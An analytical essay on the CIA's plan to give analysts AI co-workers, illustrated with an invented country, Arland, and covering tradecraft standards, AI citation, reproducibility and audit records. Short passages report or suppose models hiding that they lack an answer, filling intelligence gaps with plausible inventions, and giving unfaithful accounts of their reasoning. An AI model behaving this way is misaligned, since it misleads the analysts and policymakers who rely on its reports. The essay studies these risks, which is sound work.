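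But AI would speed up only part of those ten days. If reading takes three days, drafting two and review five, a report would still take five days even if software did the reading and drafting instantly. The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence but Not the System Around It* similarly argues that AI is shortening some stages of intelligence work much more than others, and that this mismatch causes friction. The CIA could shorten the review too, but that would remove some of the people who catch mistakes. Two retired CIA executives disagreed at the April summit about how much speed should count. Bruce Frost, who now works for the AI contractor Rhombus Power, stressed faster assessments. Wayne McCool thought the real measures were completeness and whether a tool could work at scale, the Special Competitive Studies Project reported.

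The leadership's most attractive argument is about the analysts' own work. According to the same recap, the CIA wants to free its officers from routine sifting to give them more time for critical thinking, mentoring and difficult judgments. But managers could just as easily use the saved hours to demand more reports. Analysts also learn from some of this sifting. Someone who has read 500 dull notices from Arland's port authority knows what an ordinary week looks like, and may notice sooner when something changes. If an agency automates this reading, it would have to teach analysts the same thing some other way, and mentoring might do part of that.

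### What the co-worker would do

Ellis listed the co-worker's tasks but gave no demonstration. Defense One names five: triage, flagging trends, drafting key judgments, editing for clarity and comparing drafts with tradecraft standards. Politico adds a sixth, testing conclusions. The tasks differ a good deal in how much harm a mistake could do and how easily an analyst would notice it.

In triage, the software ranks new material by its relevance to the analyst's question. A keyword search for Arland's port would miss a report that a railway has canceled its grain trains for the week. A language model could infer that the railway may need the track for something else and move the report up the list. It could also put an important report at the bottom, where nobody would see the mistake. The CIA could estimate how often this happens by having people read a random sample of the low-ranked material.

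Spotting trends means comparing material over time. The software might count one nighttime berth closure at the port in February and six in April. An analyst can easily verify that count, but it's harder to tell what the rise means. If the CIA recruited a second port employee in March, the rise may show only that the agency now hears about more of the closures. An analyst who knows about the recruitment would see this at once, but the software would need access to that fact, which the CIA guards closely.

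Drafting key judgments is the most contested item on the list. The software would read the material the analyst had gathered and write the opening lines of the assessment, probably with a likelihood and a level of confidence.

To test a conclusion, the analyst makes a judgment and the software looks for what is wrong with it. If Arland were planning an attack, what else would the analyst expect to see? Which reports fit an attack as well as they fit an exercise? Which assumptions has the analyst left unstated? Petersen wanted a middle manager to ask these questions, which nobody asked forcefully enough about the Shah of Iran. An AI co-worker could ask them on the first day, before the analyst has grown attached to the answer. Its objections could prevent a serious error, and the analyst would lose a few minutes on each bad one.

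Editing for clarity is usually harmless, but it can introduce errors. The port employee heard from a colleague that the army wanted the berths, and an editor trying to save words might cut the colleague. The sentence would be shorter and clearer, but it would misstate what the source knew. Human editors make this mistake too, so authors already have to check the edits made to their drafts.

The last task is to check a draft against tradecraft standards. Software could check that every factual statement has a source, that the text separates what a source said from what the analyst believes, and that each main judgment has a confidence level. ODNI's evaluations come after delivery, but an AI co-worker could check every draft while the author can still fix it. It would find a missing confidence level more reliably than an undeserved one, because finding an undeserved one requires judging the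 evidence.

### Whether it would do the thinking

Ellis promised that the co-worker "won't do the thinking" for analysts and, in the same sentence, that it would help draft key judgments. Liberty Nation's *CIA Boasts an Intelligence Report Has Been Written by AI*, an opinion piece, remarked sarcastically that drafting key judgments apparently involves no thinking. Ellis also called its work "basic tasks," which is an odd description of drafting key judgments, since they are the part of an assessment that a busy president is most likely to read.

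The promise could still be true, depending on who reaches the conclusion first. To write, for example, that Arland is "probably preparing to ship an armored brigade to its spring exercise, not to attack its neighbor," someone has to decide that an attack is the possibility worth ruling out and that the evidence supports "probably" but not "almost certainly." If the analyst has decided both and only wants a tighter sentence, Ellis is right. If the software reads the reports and proposes the judgment, it has done much of what people usually call thinking, even if the analyst approves every word.

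A middle way is for the software to offer three competing judgments with the evidence for each. The analyst weighs them, but considers only the options on the screen. If the tanks are a decoy and none of the three judgments mentions that possibility, the analyst may not think of it.

A defender of the plan could reply that junior analysts already draft judgments for their seniors to correct, and nobody claims that the seniors have stopped thinking. That is a fair point about responsibility. But a supervisor can ask a junior analyst why the draft says "probably," and the answer usually bears some relation to the real reason. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* argues that a model's account of its own reasoning does not reliably show why it reached its conclusion. The essay comes from a team that builds AI-based analysis for commercial clients and wants to do away with the finished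 report, so its caution is unlikely to come from nostalgia. The team uses software to handle volume and leaves judgment to people. Its members admit that human analysts often form judgments by reflex and record them badly, which makes the difference between analysts and models smaller but does not remove it.

The CIA could make Ellis's promise more credible by having analysts write down their own judgment before the software shows them one. The software could then flag where the judgments differ, making the drafting tool another way to test conclusions. Ellis does not seem to have said whether the analyst's judgment or the software's would come first.

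### Teams of agents within a decade

The co-workers are only the first stage. Ellis said that within ten years, CIA officers will manage teams of AI agents, and the agency will treat AI as a partner in its missions instead of a tool. In Arland's case, one agent might watch the port around the clock while a second searches thirty years of reporting for similar movements. A third could draft an assessment and a fourth could look for flaws in it. The analyst would set the question, resolve conflicts between the agents' findings and decide whether the result is good enough to send up the chain.

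Legal Tech Monitor describes this as a move from a human "in the loop" to a human "on the loop," where the work continues unless the person steps in. These terms probably come from the technologist who wrote the account rather than from Ellis, but they fit the plan. Four agents could make thousands of small choices in an afternoon about which reports to open, and no analyst could approve each one.

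Ellis also said people would make the "key decisions," but agents make it harder to tell which decisions those are. Sending the assessment to the president is obviously one. If an agent set aside the only report that mentioned field hospitals, though, that choice may have mattered more, and nobody would have recognized it as a decision at the time.

The ten-year forecast may also be too slow. Raman said in 2025 that the field was moving so fast that it was hard to keep up week to week, and Ratcliffe said this June that he could not predict how fast AI would advance. The CIA's security rules and review habits could easily delay the plan more than the technology does.

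### 300 projects and a reorganization

Ellis's main evidence of progress was a figure of about 300 AI projects in 2025, but accounts differ on what the CIA did with them. Defense One reported that the agency "had" more than 300, the Special Competitive Studies Project that it was "already managing" over 300, and Politico that it "tested" 300. These could describe quite different situations, because an agency that tested 300 projects may still be managing only a small share of them.

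Politico mentions that, besides its work on large datasets and translation, the CIA is trying to get AI to its officers abroad who collect secrets, but doesn't say whether those tools are among the 300 projects. The number of projects is a poor measure of scale, because Osiris, which has thousands of users, would count as one project, and so would a three-week trial by two officers.

The CIA has not said how many of the projects its officers now use every day, how many failed, how much time they saved or what mistakes they made. The number of projects does show broad interest within the agency. By 2025 Raman's office had built a shared platform for running AI models and a searchable collection of tools and datasets, and had helped set up a training center, so a team with an idea would not have to start from nothing.

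Ratcliffe's speech of June 30, 2026 dealt mostly with this kind of groundwork. A presidential memorandum that month also told intelligence agencies to buy AI faster and work more with private companies, according to *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (Collins, 2026). The NSA was planning its own reorganization, including a new AI center due to be fully running in January 2027.

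At the CIA, Ratcliffe had turned the Directorate of Digital Innovation into the Directorate of Mission Systems. The old directorate had also handled offensive cyber operations and open-source intelligence. The new one concentrates on cybersecurity, data and the computer systems the rest of the agency relies on. Offensive hacking now belongs to the Center for Cyber Intelligence, according to SC Media's *CIA reorganizes to embrace AI and quantum computing* (2026). Ratcliffe said the change was more than "redrawn lines on an org chart." He also mentioned faster purchasing and a single office for dealing with companies.

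For the co-workers, the most important part of the speech is what Ratcliffe called "an aggressive data sprint," in which the CIA would put its data into standard forms, connect its separate holdings and train officers to use the results. A co-worker can use only what its search can find. If one database lists the tanks under "berth 5" and another under map coordinates, the software may fail to connect the two entries and so leave one out of its draft.

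Connecting the holdings will conflict with the CIA's habit of keeping its best material separate. In 2016, an AI co-worker with the same access as most contributors to the Russia assessment would have missed the crucial report on Putin. One with wider access might have revealed the report to people not supposed to know about it. The sprint can fix incompatible formats, but someone still has to decide who can see which material.

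Ratcliffe summed up his approach as taking "smart risks," experimenting and correcting course along the way, and said the CIA would not "make perfect the enemy of good." This is sensible for many of the 300 projects, but it suits translation and triage better than key judgments, because the agency can correct a mistake only if it finds out about it. If a translation tool is bad, linguists will notice within days and the agency can replace it. A mistaken judgment about a foreign leader's intentions may go undiscovered for years, and by then the president may have acted on it.

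Officials have said very little since about the progress of the co-worker rollout. Otto reported that Ellis said on September 8 that AI could cut tasks from hundreds of hours to hours, but Otto's report includes no specific task or number of analysts. Ellis also said the Directorate of Mission Systems was meant to get technology to the workforce "rapidly and efficiently." Published accounts of Ratcliffe's December interview cover the race with China but not the rollout.

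Eight months after the announcement, the public signs of progress are a new directorate, a data project and advanced models that some officers can use. No official seems to have said publicly whether any analytic platform has a co-worker built in. That doesn't show the plan is late, because it had roughly two years to run and the CIA rarely discusses its software.

### Replacing the finished report

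Some supporters of AI in intelligence think Ellis's plan is too timid because AI co-workers would only help analysts produce the same kind of document faster. They want to change or abandon the intelligence cycle, the traditional sequence in which agencies collect information, process it, analyze it and send out a product.

The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* has the most detailed design. Analysts would record each judgment as structured data when they make it, including how reliable a source is, how much weight its information deserves and how likely an event is. They would update the record daily, much as traders revalue their holdings. Policymakers would put questions to a chat program instead of waiting for a paper. The program would answer from the analysts' latest judgments and tailor its answers to each policymaker's concerns.

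Because the system keeps every judgment as the analyst first made it, managers could score the judgments later. The essay suggests the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. An analyst who gave an 80 percent chance that Arland's brigade was going to the exercise would score 0.04 if it went (0.2 squared) and 0.64 if it didn't (0.8 squared). Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50 percent gets 0.25. Over a few hundred forecasts, the average shows whether an analyst does better than that.

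The essay says this would make accuracy measurable for the first time in history. That is too strong, because the psychologist Philip Tetlock's forecasting projects, which it mentions, scored forecasters long before today's language models existed. Many important judgments also never get a clear answer. People still dispute whether Putin "aspired" to help Trump in 2016, so no score for that judgment would satisfy both sides. The permanent record might be worth having anyway. In 2025, reviewers of the Russia assessment had to reconstruct who had believed what in 2016, which such a record could have shown them.

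It is less clear who would review the answers. In the proposed service, people make the judgments, but a chat program writes the answer when a policymaker asks, and no supervisor or editor reads it first. The program could turn "probably going to the exercise" into "going to the exercise." A careful reader could look up the underlying judgment, but a president between two meetings probably wouldn't. The essay acknowledges that its approach does not in itself make analysts more accurate and does not yet have a long track record.

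Schlickenmaier, a former CIA senior analyst, is working toward something similar from inside the profession. *Software-Defined Intelligence* sets out six forms of a new approach to tradecraft and the investments and policy changes needed to support it. It warns that intelligence agencies could become obsolete before they know it. The earlier *Agile Analysis* recommended the methods of start-up companies, which typically release an early version of a product and improve it using customers' reactions. This is harder to do with a warning of war than with software, because an early version that turns out to be wrong may already have set troops moving.

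The most ambitious proposal came from the CIA's own technology directorate. In *Emergent Intelligence*, Grunspan, Smith and VanderVeen (2025) propose that collection, analysis and delivery happen at the same time, in a network of teams that combine people and AI. They were writing for themselves, not for the agency. They describe three phases, starting with AI automating repetitive work while people verify its output. AI then becomes a collaborator that combines many kinds of data and helps develop hypotheses. In the last phase, it acts as a "strategic partner" that monitors world events and develops strategies, while people concentrate on oversight, ethics and final decisions.

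Ellis's co-workers would fall somewhere in the first two phases, and his "autonomous mission partner" sounds rather like the third, although he is not known to have cited the article. The second phase, in which the AI would "synthesize new data to fill gaps," needs more explanation than the article gives. Synthesizing data is normal practice in some kinds of statistics, but every factual statement in an intelligence assessment needs a source. Filling a gap with a plausible invention is worse than leaving it empty, unless the reader can tell which parts the software filled.

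The larger change is that intelligence would be used to influence what Arland does, as well as to tell policymakers what it is likely to do. In the third phase, the AI "autonomously detects and exploits opportunities to influence adversarial behavior." The teams would design subtle interventions, watch the results and adjust them. They would also make decisions within their missions without referring them to superiors.

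Charles Russo, who writes a newsletter on critical thinking, objected to this six days before Ellis's speech. Russo (2026) argues in *Emergent Intelligence or Emergent Advocacy?* that the proposal blurs the line between analysis and advocacy. Under ODNI's guidance, intelligence informs decisions and does not recommend policy, and ICD 203 requires analysts to stay independent of political considerations. Russo does not object to AI that improves sourcing, clarifies uncertainty or tests assumptions, which would cover most of Ellis's list. It might also cover the searchable service, which is meant to inform readers and not to influence adversaries.

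Grunspan and her colleagues do not appear to have replied publicly. Their article contains part of an answer, since they keep people in charge of final decisions and ask them to make sure that AI-driven strategies are ethical and serve the national interest. They could add that the CIA has always done more than analyze. Its Directorate of Operations carries out covert action to try to influence events abroad.

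But the CIA has a separate directorate for analysis, while *Emergent Intelligence* would have the same teams design an intervention and judge its results. Imagine that a team spreads a rumor in Arland's port to discourage the army from moving its tanks. A week later, the army sends the tanks home. The team has every reason to conclude that the rumor worked, and its software has been following the same plan. Meanwhile, the port employee hears the rumor from a colleague and tells a case officer, so it returns to the CIA as a raw intelligence report.

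## The case for rewriting the rules of analysis first

Some supporters of AI in analysis want the agencies to change their standards before software starts drafting key judgments. US analysts follow detailed rules on sources, uncertainty and argument, but officials signed the two main ones in 2015, when they could assume that a person had reached every conclusion in an assessment.

### Who wants new rules

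Debora Pfaff, an associate professor of research at the National Intelligence University, made a broad case for new rules in June 2026. Better satellites and databases gave analysts more to reason about, but a language model can also suggest which question to ask and which explanations to consider. An analyst who starts from an AI summary headed "Signs of attack preparations in Arland" will probably look for different evidence than one who starts from "Changes in port traffic." Pfaff also expects analysts to give polished text too much weight and to drift toward the most common interpretation. Pfaff believes that AI cannot think, but the case for new rules doesn't depend on that, because a model that reasoned better than most analysts would probably influence them more.

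Two opinion essays in The Cipher Brief take a similar view but are keener on AI. One, on tradecraft reform, says analysts should disclose the data that went into an AI tool, the prompts they used and their reasons for choosing that model. The other, on the uneven pace of AI adoption, says leaders should redesign the standards for sourcing and confidence, which were built around human work.

Wayne McCool, the former CIA executive who wants analysts to experiment without showing policymakers unrefined results, fits this group more loosely because he is not known to have called for a halt until new rules exist. He and Bruce Frost discussed the subject on Intel at the Edge's podcast *Is AI Actually Useful for Intelligence Analysis?*, which has segments on whether analysts can cite AI, whether anyone can audit a model and why a model's results are hard to repeat.

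According to the essay on uneven adoption, Ellis asks how analysts should source and validate AI-assisted work, how much confidence to assign to a machine-generated insight, how analysts can separate the software's synthesis from human judgment, and what standards should apply to AI-generated content in finished intelligence.

These may not be Ellis's own questions. The author first reports Ellis saying that analysts were trying out ways to evaluate, validate and cite AI-assisted insights. The questions follow without attribution, and the author calls them Ellis's only near the end. The remarks about analysis that journalists quoted from the April speech don't include them. The author most likely turned a general remark by Ellis into four questions.

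### What ICD 203 and ICD 206 require

The current rules grew out of a faulty estimate of Iraq's weapons programs that US intelligence agencies produced in 2002. Congress responded with a 2004 law that required ODNI to put someone in charge of the quality of finished intelligence, as McMahon recounts in *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* (2024). ODNI issued the first version of ICD 203 in 2007 and replaced it in 2015.

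The current text, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), contains five analytic standards. Analysis must be objective, independent of political considerations, timely and based on all available sources. It must also meet nine tradecraft standards, which require analysts to:

1. describe the quality and credibility of their sources, data and methods
2. express and explain the uncertainty in their main judgments
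3. separate what the sources reported from what the analysts assume or conclude
4. consider plausible alternatives
5. address what matters to the reader and what follows from the findings
6. argue clearly and logically, and acknowledge important evidence on the other side
7. explain whether a judgment has changed since earlier assessments
8. make accurate judgments, without avoiding hard ones for fear of being wrong
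9. use maps, charts and other visuals where they help

For likelihood, ICD 203 ties words to percentages:

| Words | Chance |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance; remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely; highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely; improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance; roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely; probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely; highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain; nearly certain | 95–99% |

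Likelihood is about the event, while confidence is about the evidence and reasoning behind the judgment. A fair coin has a roughly even chance of landing heads, and anyone can say so with high confidence. Because readers mix the two up, analysts are not allowed to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence.

Analysts don't always follow the scale. A contributor to The Cipher Brief who has written and edited thousands of assessments recalls that only a tiny percentage used it, and calls it restrictive and cumbersome. Analysts often write "likely," but readers can't assume they mean 55 to 80 percent.

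Under ICD 206, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, analysts must add a numbered endnote whenever they cite a source directly or a specific judgment depends on one. The endnote identifies who produced the source, when they produced it, and how a reader with the right clearance can find it. A source descriptor covers whatever affects the source's credibility, such as access, motives or the age of the information. Analysts should cite the most original usable source, so they would cite the port employee's report rather than an earlier assessment that quoted it.

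Both directives cover analytic products, but the AI-written report that Ellis announced is somewhat more likely to have been a raw intelligence report. If so, probably neither directive applied to it.

ODNI does not appear to have revised either directive in 2025 or 2026, though the evidence is thin. The last known changes to ICD 203, in 2022 and 2023, dealt with the office that hears analysts' complaints and with annual training. An archived official list, ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives*, carries a notice that the policies are under review for compliance with "Executive direction." The Federation of American Scientists' dated list, also titled *Intelligence Community Directives*, lacks even the 2022 and 2023 changes. In March 2026 an ODNI official told Defense One (2026) that the office was working to align systems and policies across agencies, but the example given was cloud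 computing.

### Testing three sentences about Arland

Suppose that around May 10 the CIA judged that Arland was probably preparing for an exercise and not an attack. On May 20 an AI co-worker drafts this update, which is also invented:

> We have high confidence that Arland is likely to attack its neighbor by June 15. A reliable source reports that the army has requisitioned three berths, and satellite images show two field hospitals near the port. Arland may instead be planning a larger exercise, but this is unlikely.

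Endnotes link the second sentence to the port employee's report and a satellite image.

A simple program could catch the first mistake, which is using "high confidence" and "likely" in the same sentence. It could also confirm that "likely" and "unlikely" are on the scale and calculate how much probability they leave for other possibilities. If an attack has at least a 55 percent chance and an exercise at least 20 percent, up to 25 percent remains. The draft mentions no other possibilities, so a person or a language model would have to think of them, such as a show of force to win concessions. No program can tell from the wording alone whether "likely" should have been "very likely."

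The program could also confirm that both endnotes lead to real documents. A language model could then compare the draft with the port employee's report and find that the employee had only heard from a colleague that the army wanted the berths. It could also flag the word "reliable", because the raw report said only that the employee's earlier information had mostly proved accurate. ICD 206 requires analysts to explain any substantial change to the description of a source.

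Whether to believe the employee this time is a separate question. Arland's security service may have caught the employee last week and started supplying false information. If so, the documents might not show it. A case officer who noticed that the employee seemed nervous at their last meeting could have better evidence than any text the software can search.

The image shows only tents and vehicles, so calling them "field hospitals" is already an interpretation. The draft also rests on the unstated assumption that Arland wouldn't bring field hospitals to an exercise. McMahon, a US government intelligence analyst, worked out what an AI tool would have to do to meet the standards on assumptions and alternatives. In McMahon's example, a surveillance team follows a suspected spy who runs red lights and drives the wrong way down a one-way street. The tool should report those facts before it calls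 the driving evasive, and cite a basis for that judgment. A good language model might find the assumption about field hospitals if an analyst asked it to look, but the analyst would have to decide whether the assumption was reasonable.

The third sentence would also pass a checklist, because it contains an alternative. But it gives no reason to think an exercise is unlikely, and doesn't include any sign that would show Arland was planning one after all. McMahon would require the tool to explain why the alternative was weaker. A model could easily add that explanation, but the CIA still wouldn't know whether anyone had seriously considered the possibility of an exercise. An analyst who believed Arland was planning an exercise and had to defend that view to colleagues would probably search harder for evidence.

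Comparing the draft with the CIA's other holdings would show that it fails to mention that analysts have still seen no extra ammunition, which is evidence against an attack. It also doesn't explain what an attack would mean for US citizens in the region. A map of the port might help too. Nobody can check the forecast's accuracy until June 15, but a program can confirm that it names an event and a date.

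The draft also reverses the CIA's earlier judgment without mentioning it. Software could retrieve the May 10 assessment and flag the contradiction, but finding out why the judgment changed is harder. The field hospitals are an obvious reason, since the earlier assessment listed them as a warning sign. But suppose the CIA also switched to a newer model on May 15. That model might have predicted an attack even from the old evidence. To find out, the CIA would have to run the new model on only the documents available on May 10, and the old model on today's documents. It could do this only if it had kept the old model and a list of the documents that model was given.

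There may be no accepted way to run such checks in general. The intelligence staff of an Air Force wing poses this as an open research question in Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*.

### Whether an analyst can cite AI

ODNI partly answered this question in December 2024, when it added rules for AI tools to ICS 206-01, its standard for citing public and commercial information. A trainer told Federal News Network that the standard applies to all-source analysis as well as open-source reporting. According to Pangea Research, the reader should get enough detail to judge what the tool contributed and how far to trust it. Zubic's *ICS 206–01*, a checklist for analysts, includes the tool's name, the model's version and settings, its measured performance and the origin of its training data. Analysts may struggle with the last item because companies rarely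 disclose everything they trained a model on.

Such a citation suits some outputs better than others. If computer vision software counts 14 tanks in an image, the count is new information, and the reader needs to know how often the software is wrong. An analyst who uses an Osiris summary of three newspapers should cite only the newspapers, because citing the summary as well would make three sources look like four.

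A language model's conclusion that an attack is likely is a judgment, not new evidence, so the analyst has to support it from the documents or leave it out. An endnote naming the model would show the president where the judgment came from, but not why to believe it. Such an endnote would be close to the "black box" answer that Linda Weissgold, the former head of CIA analysis, thought no president should accept.

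Even a proper citation may not let a reader repeat the work. Mason's *Reliable and Verifiable OSINT* reproduces the standard's sample description of a generative AI source. The sample includes the name of a made-up platform and the full prompt, a request for a formal report on Beijing with citations from *National Geographic*. An analyst could type that prompt into the same product a year later and get a different report.

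### Why the same question gets different answers

A language model usually chooses each fragment of text partly at random. If each choice has a 99 percent chance of matching the previous run, provided everything before it matched, the chance that a paragraph of 100 fragments comes out identical is 0.99 to the 100th power, or about 37 percent. Most of the differences will be harmless changes of wording. But if the model writes "likely" in one run and "roughly even chance" in another, it will probably write the rest of each draft to support the phrase it chose.

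Engineers can turn off the randomness so that the model always picks the top-rated fragment. Small differences can still remain, because computers round numbers and a busy server may add them in a different order each time.

According to Pangea Research, answers also change with the model's version, the wording of the prompt and any system-level instructions, which an operator adds and the user may never see. They depend on the stored documents too. A search on May 20 may find reports that didn't exist on May 10, and two analysts with different clearances may get different answers on the same morning.

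The CIA could use this variation by asking the same question 20 times. If an attack came out as likely in 14 drafts and unlikely in six, the analyst would know that any single draft's conclusion depended partly on chance. Twenty matching drafts would be less informative than they look, since all 20 could share a mistake.

### What an audit record would need

To let someone reconstruct how an AI-written assessment came about, the CIA would have to keep:

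- the exact version of the model and its settings
- every instruction the model received, including those the analyst didn't see
- the searches it ran, the documents they returned and the text it used from each
- the results from any other software it used
- each draft, with the changes people made

With this record, a reviewer could discover that the search had never returned the report about ammunition. To reproduce the text exactly, the CIA would also need a working copy of the model and the software that ran it, but a commercial supplier may retire a model or refuse to hand over a copy.

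The existing rules might preserve some of this, but perhaps not for long enough. ICD 206 requires agencies to keep a record of short-lived sources, such as the transcript of a chat session, for at least a year. In 2015 that presumably meant a chat between people, but it would also cover an exchange with a chatbot that an analyst cites. If an assessment covers a set future period, the agency must keep the record for that period or five years, whichever is shorter. The CIA's review of the 2016 Russia assessment came more than eight years later. The assessment and its endnotes would still have existed, but an agency that kept its AI records only for the minimum time would no longer have had them.

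A complete record would also be dangerous to lose. One file could contain the question the CIA was asking, the secret reports relevant to it and the conclusions that analysts rejected. The agency would have to guard it at least as closely as the assessment.

### Rules that exist and rules that reformers want

The agencies already have some of the rules that reformers want. ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a directive known as ICD 505, requires them to audit their AI periodically, record each model in a registry and keep outputs traceable to inputs as far as practicable. Staff remain responsible for analysis that draws on AI. A federal statute also calls for policies on audit documentation and on tracking how changes to a model affect linked systems, according to PolicyRisk's summary, *Title 50, §3334m*.

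ICD 505 also requires agencies to tell recipients, for example with a watermark, when AI has produced or substantially influenced the data they receive. This requirement isn't limited to analytic products, so it should normally have applied to the report Ellis announced, even if that was a raw report. But agencies may withhold the notice to protect operations, sources, methods or security, and much of the CIA's output could fit that exception. Most of the directive also doesn't apply to free public AI tools that analysts use unmodified and on the same terms as everyone else. An analyst who asked a public chatbot about shipping in Arland might therefore leave no audit trail.

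The reformers want more specific duties, and several want them in the standards for analysis. Pfaff would require analysts to separate the AI's contribution from their own and describe the prompts. Pfaff also wants agencies to protect formal dissent, use more than one model and investigate when AI-derived judgments lead to mistakes. The Cipher Brief's essay on tradecraft reform calls for building the standards into the software. McMahon drafted a paragraph for ICD 203 that would require analysts to rely on independent judgment and be able to explain their reasoning, evidence and confidence. McMahon also proposed that one committee imagine how agencies will use AI in a crisis and another work out how that use could lead to an intelligence failure.

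The most extensive labeling proposal, published by Air University, is for Air Force writing. Each document would carry a prominent notice that AI helped write it and a statement that someone verified the AI's text. Each AI-written passage would also have its own citation. NGA's template for machine-generated products already includes something like the proposed notice.

Labels on individual passages would be hard to keep accurate. An AI co-worker might draft a sentence, an analyst might rewrite half of it, and the software might then shorten the result. McMahon also points out that analysts may not know when AI helped produce the findings they rely on. Readers would learn less from knowing who typed a sentence than from knowing whether the analyst reached the judgment before seeing the software's version, which a timestamped log could show.

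A defender of the current rules could argue that ICD 203 applies to the product, whether a person or an AI wrote it. McMahon concedes that the requirement to describe methods could already cover a note on AI use. The mock assessment supports this argument, because nearly all its flaws break existing rules. The reformers therefore have a stronger case for requiring new records than for adding new principles.

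Confidence is an exception, because ICD 203 defines it as the analyst's confidence in the basis for a judgment. When software drafts "we have high confidence," no analyst has formed that view yet, and a tired analyst may approve the phrase because it sounds right. McMahon's paragraph would help, and a revised rule could go further by requiring analysts to set the confidence level themselves.

### The cost of waiting

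Writing new rules could take years. Five years passed between the faulty Iraq estimate and the first ICD 203, and AI models now change within months. The Cipher Brief's essay on tradecraft reform calls for new standards but also warns that private companies and foreign governments won't wait for them.

Delay also wouldn't stop analysts from using AI. They already have tools such as Osiris and ChatDIA, and without common rules each office will develop its own practices. This is as much a reason to write the rules quickly as to adopt the software quickly. Congress may make the agencies move faster. A May 2026 bill from the Senate Intelligence Committee (2026) has a section on improving the agencies' AI policies and standards, but its section on clear labels covers choosing targets, not finished assessments.

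The two sides disagree less about translation and triage than about key judgments. The agencies could therefore let analysts experiment, as McCool suggests, but keep AI-drafted judgments from policymakers until ODNI has settled how to source them and whose confidence they express. They should start keeping records now, because nobody can later recover a prompt or a list of search results that the software didn't save.

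## The case against letting AI write intelligence judgments

Some skeptics think no set of rules would make AI-drafted judgments acceptable. They object to using software to decide what the evidence means, though most accept using it to translate, search and summarize. Some of their reasons have held up better than others.

### What skeptics argued in 2024

In March 2024 the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence* published an essay by a former defense intelligence officer who called the drive to put generative AI into the agencies' most sensitive systems "irresponsible, at best." The author still agreed with Borene's *This Piece Was Written by a Machine* (2020) that software might take over many routine updates and summaries if people checked them. The author also expected AI to outdo the best human specialists at some tasks, such as working out where a photograph was taken.

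The main argument was that facts don't settle the most important intelligence questions. The number of tanks on Arland's rail cars has a right answer, even if Arland hides some of them, but whether Arland's president will order an attack may not have one yet, because the president may not have decided. The author also argued that generative AI is good at finding regularities, while intelligence failures come from the exceptions. Analysts who spend years on one country also develop a feel for its leaders that they can't fully put into words, so a model can't learn it from text.

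Several of the essay's premises are now out of date. The author pointed out that the models of the day were not search engines, and cited a lawyer whose chatbot had invented court decisions. Models now routinely search for documents and cite what they find, and they invent things less often. The author also noted that researchers had suggested models trained on AI-written text might eventually lose the ability to form coherent sentences. The web now contains a lot of such text, yet new models write better than older ones. The author thought people were better at novel and unstructured problems, but current models solve hard problems whose solutions were not in their training text.

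The author may still be right that no amount of data can predict novel events in a complicated world. But human analysts can't reliably predict them either, so this doesn't settle whether a human or an AI should draft the judgment.

The essay's warnings about deception and dependence have held up better, because they don't assume that the models are bad.

### Writing as a way of thinking

Many people find out what they think by writing it down. An analyst might start a paragraph believing that two port employees have independently confirmed Arland's exercise, then notice while explaining the evidence that both heard it from the same colleague. If software writes the whole paragraph, the analyst may never notice the shared source.

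*Why Write in the Age of AI?* (From the Green Notebook, 2025) argues to a military audience that writing is worth keeping as practice in reasoning. People who rely on GPS may lose the skill of using a map and compass, but reasoning guides everything they do. The author used generative AI for the article and evidently didn't think this defeated the purpose.

Editing can also make people think, and Malphurs heavily reworked the model's draft of the article on Becker. But Malphurs already had a view of the subject to compare the draft with, while an analyst who sees the software's judgment first may not have one.

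The Cipher Brief's essay on replacing the intelligence cycle contains another reply, arguing that between reports an analyst's judgment has existed only in the analyst's head, and only vaguely. If writing produces the thinking, analysts in the traditional system do most of it when a report is due. The daily record the essay proposes might lead analysts to think more, and would keep steps that the finished report leaves out, but only if the analysts write the reasons themselves.

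The objection would still apply to a more accurate model. As long as the CIA wants a person to understand a judgment well enough to defend it, that person has to work through the evidence somehow.

### Analysts who have never drafted

The supervisors who now catch mistakes in drafts learned to do so partly by making the same mistakes. If AI co-workers arrive in 2028 and it takes about ten years to become a good reviewer, the first reviewers who did little drafting will take over in the late 2030s. The CIA might not notice the problem until then, when many of the people who could have taught the new reviewers will have retired.

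Experienced staff could lose skills too. Just Security's *AI's Hidden National Security Cost* warns that regular use of generative AI may erode the thinking skills that national security work depends on. Another Just Security article, *Harnessing the Transformative Potential of AI in Intelligence Analysis*, presents AI as a way to cope with a shortage of expertise. Buyouts and early retirements have reduced the number of experienced analysts while data has grown. That is a good reason to want help now, but the departures also leave fewer people to teach beginners.

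*All-Source Intelligence Analysts as Confident Consumers of AI-Enabled Outputs* (2026) recommends basic AI training for analysts, without the specialized courses needed to build AI tools. This training would teach a new analyst how models fail, but not how to recognize a weak argument about Arland.

The CIA could have new analysts write their first drafts unaided for two years and then compare them with the software's versions. They might learn faster than their predecessors, because the software would respond within a minute, while a busy supervisor might take two days. But the agency would lose some of the time the tools were supposed to save. As the software's drafts improve, managers will find it harder to justify having a beginner write a worse one.

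### What the model has not read

A commercial model may have learned from thousands of public articles about Arland's army, but presumably from none of the CIA's secret reports. According to the 2024 essay, models learn from a narrow, mostly English-language slice of the internet, which might suit foreign services studying the United States better than it suits the CIA. The Cipher Brief essay on uneven AI adoption argues that AI suits satellite images, intercepts and public material because they are plentiful and agencies can measure the results. Careful analysis and work with secret sources are harder to speed up.

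Retrieval fills part of the gap, but the model may still lack the background to interpret the secret reports it receives. Suppose Arland always announces its spring exercise for April, but twenty years of CIA reporting show it often slips to May. If the search returns only this month's reports, the model may treat tanks moving in May as suspicious. An experienced analyst would recognize the usual delay, and the model could account for it too if somebody had written the pattern down and the search had found it.

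Speakers at a University of Virginia conference in April 2026 raised two problems that would make this worse, according to NSDPI's *Expert Panel Scrutinizes the Tradecraft Implications of AI* (2026). Amy McAuliffe, a visiting professor at Notre Dame, said AI models strongly favor recent information. Rebecca Hersman of the Centre for the Governance of AI said models' strong tendency to be helpful means they tend not to acknowledge when they lack an answer.

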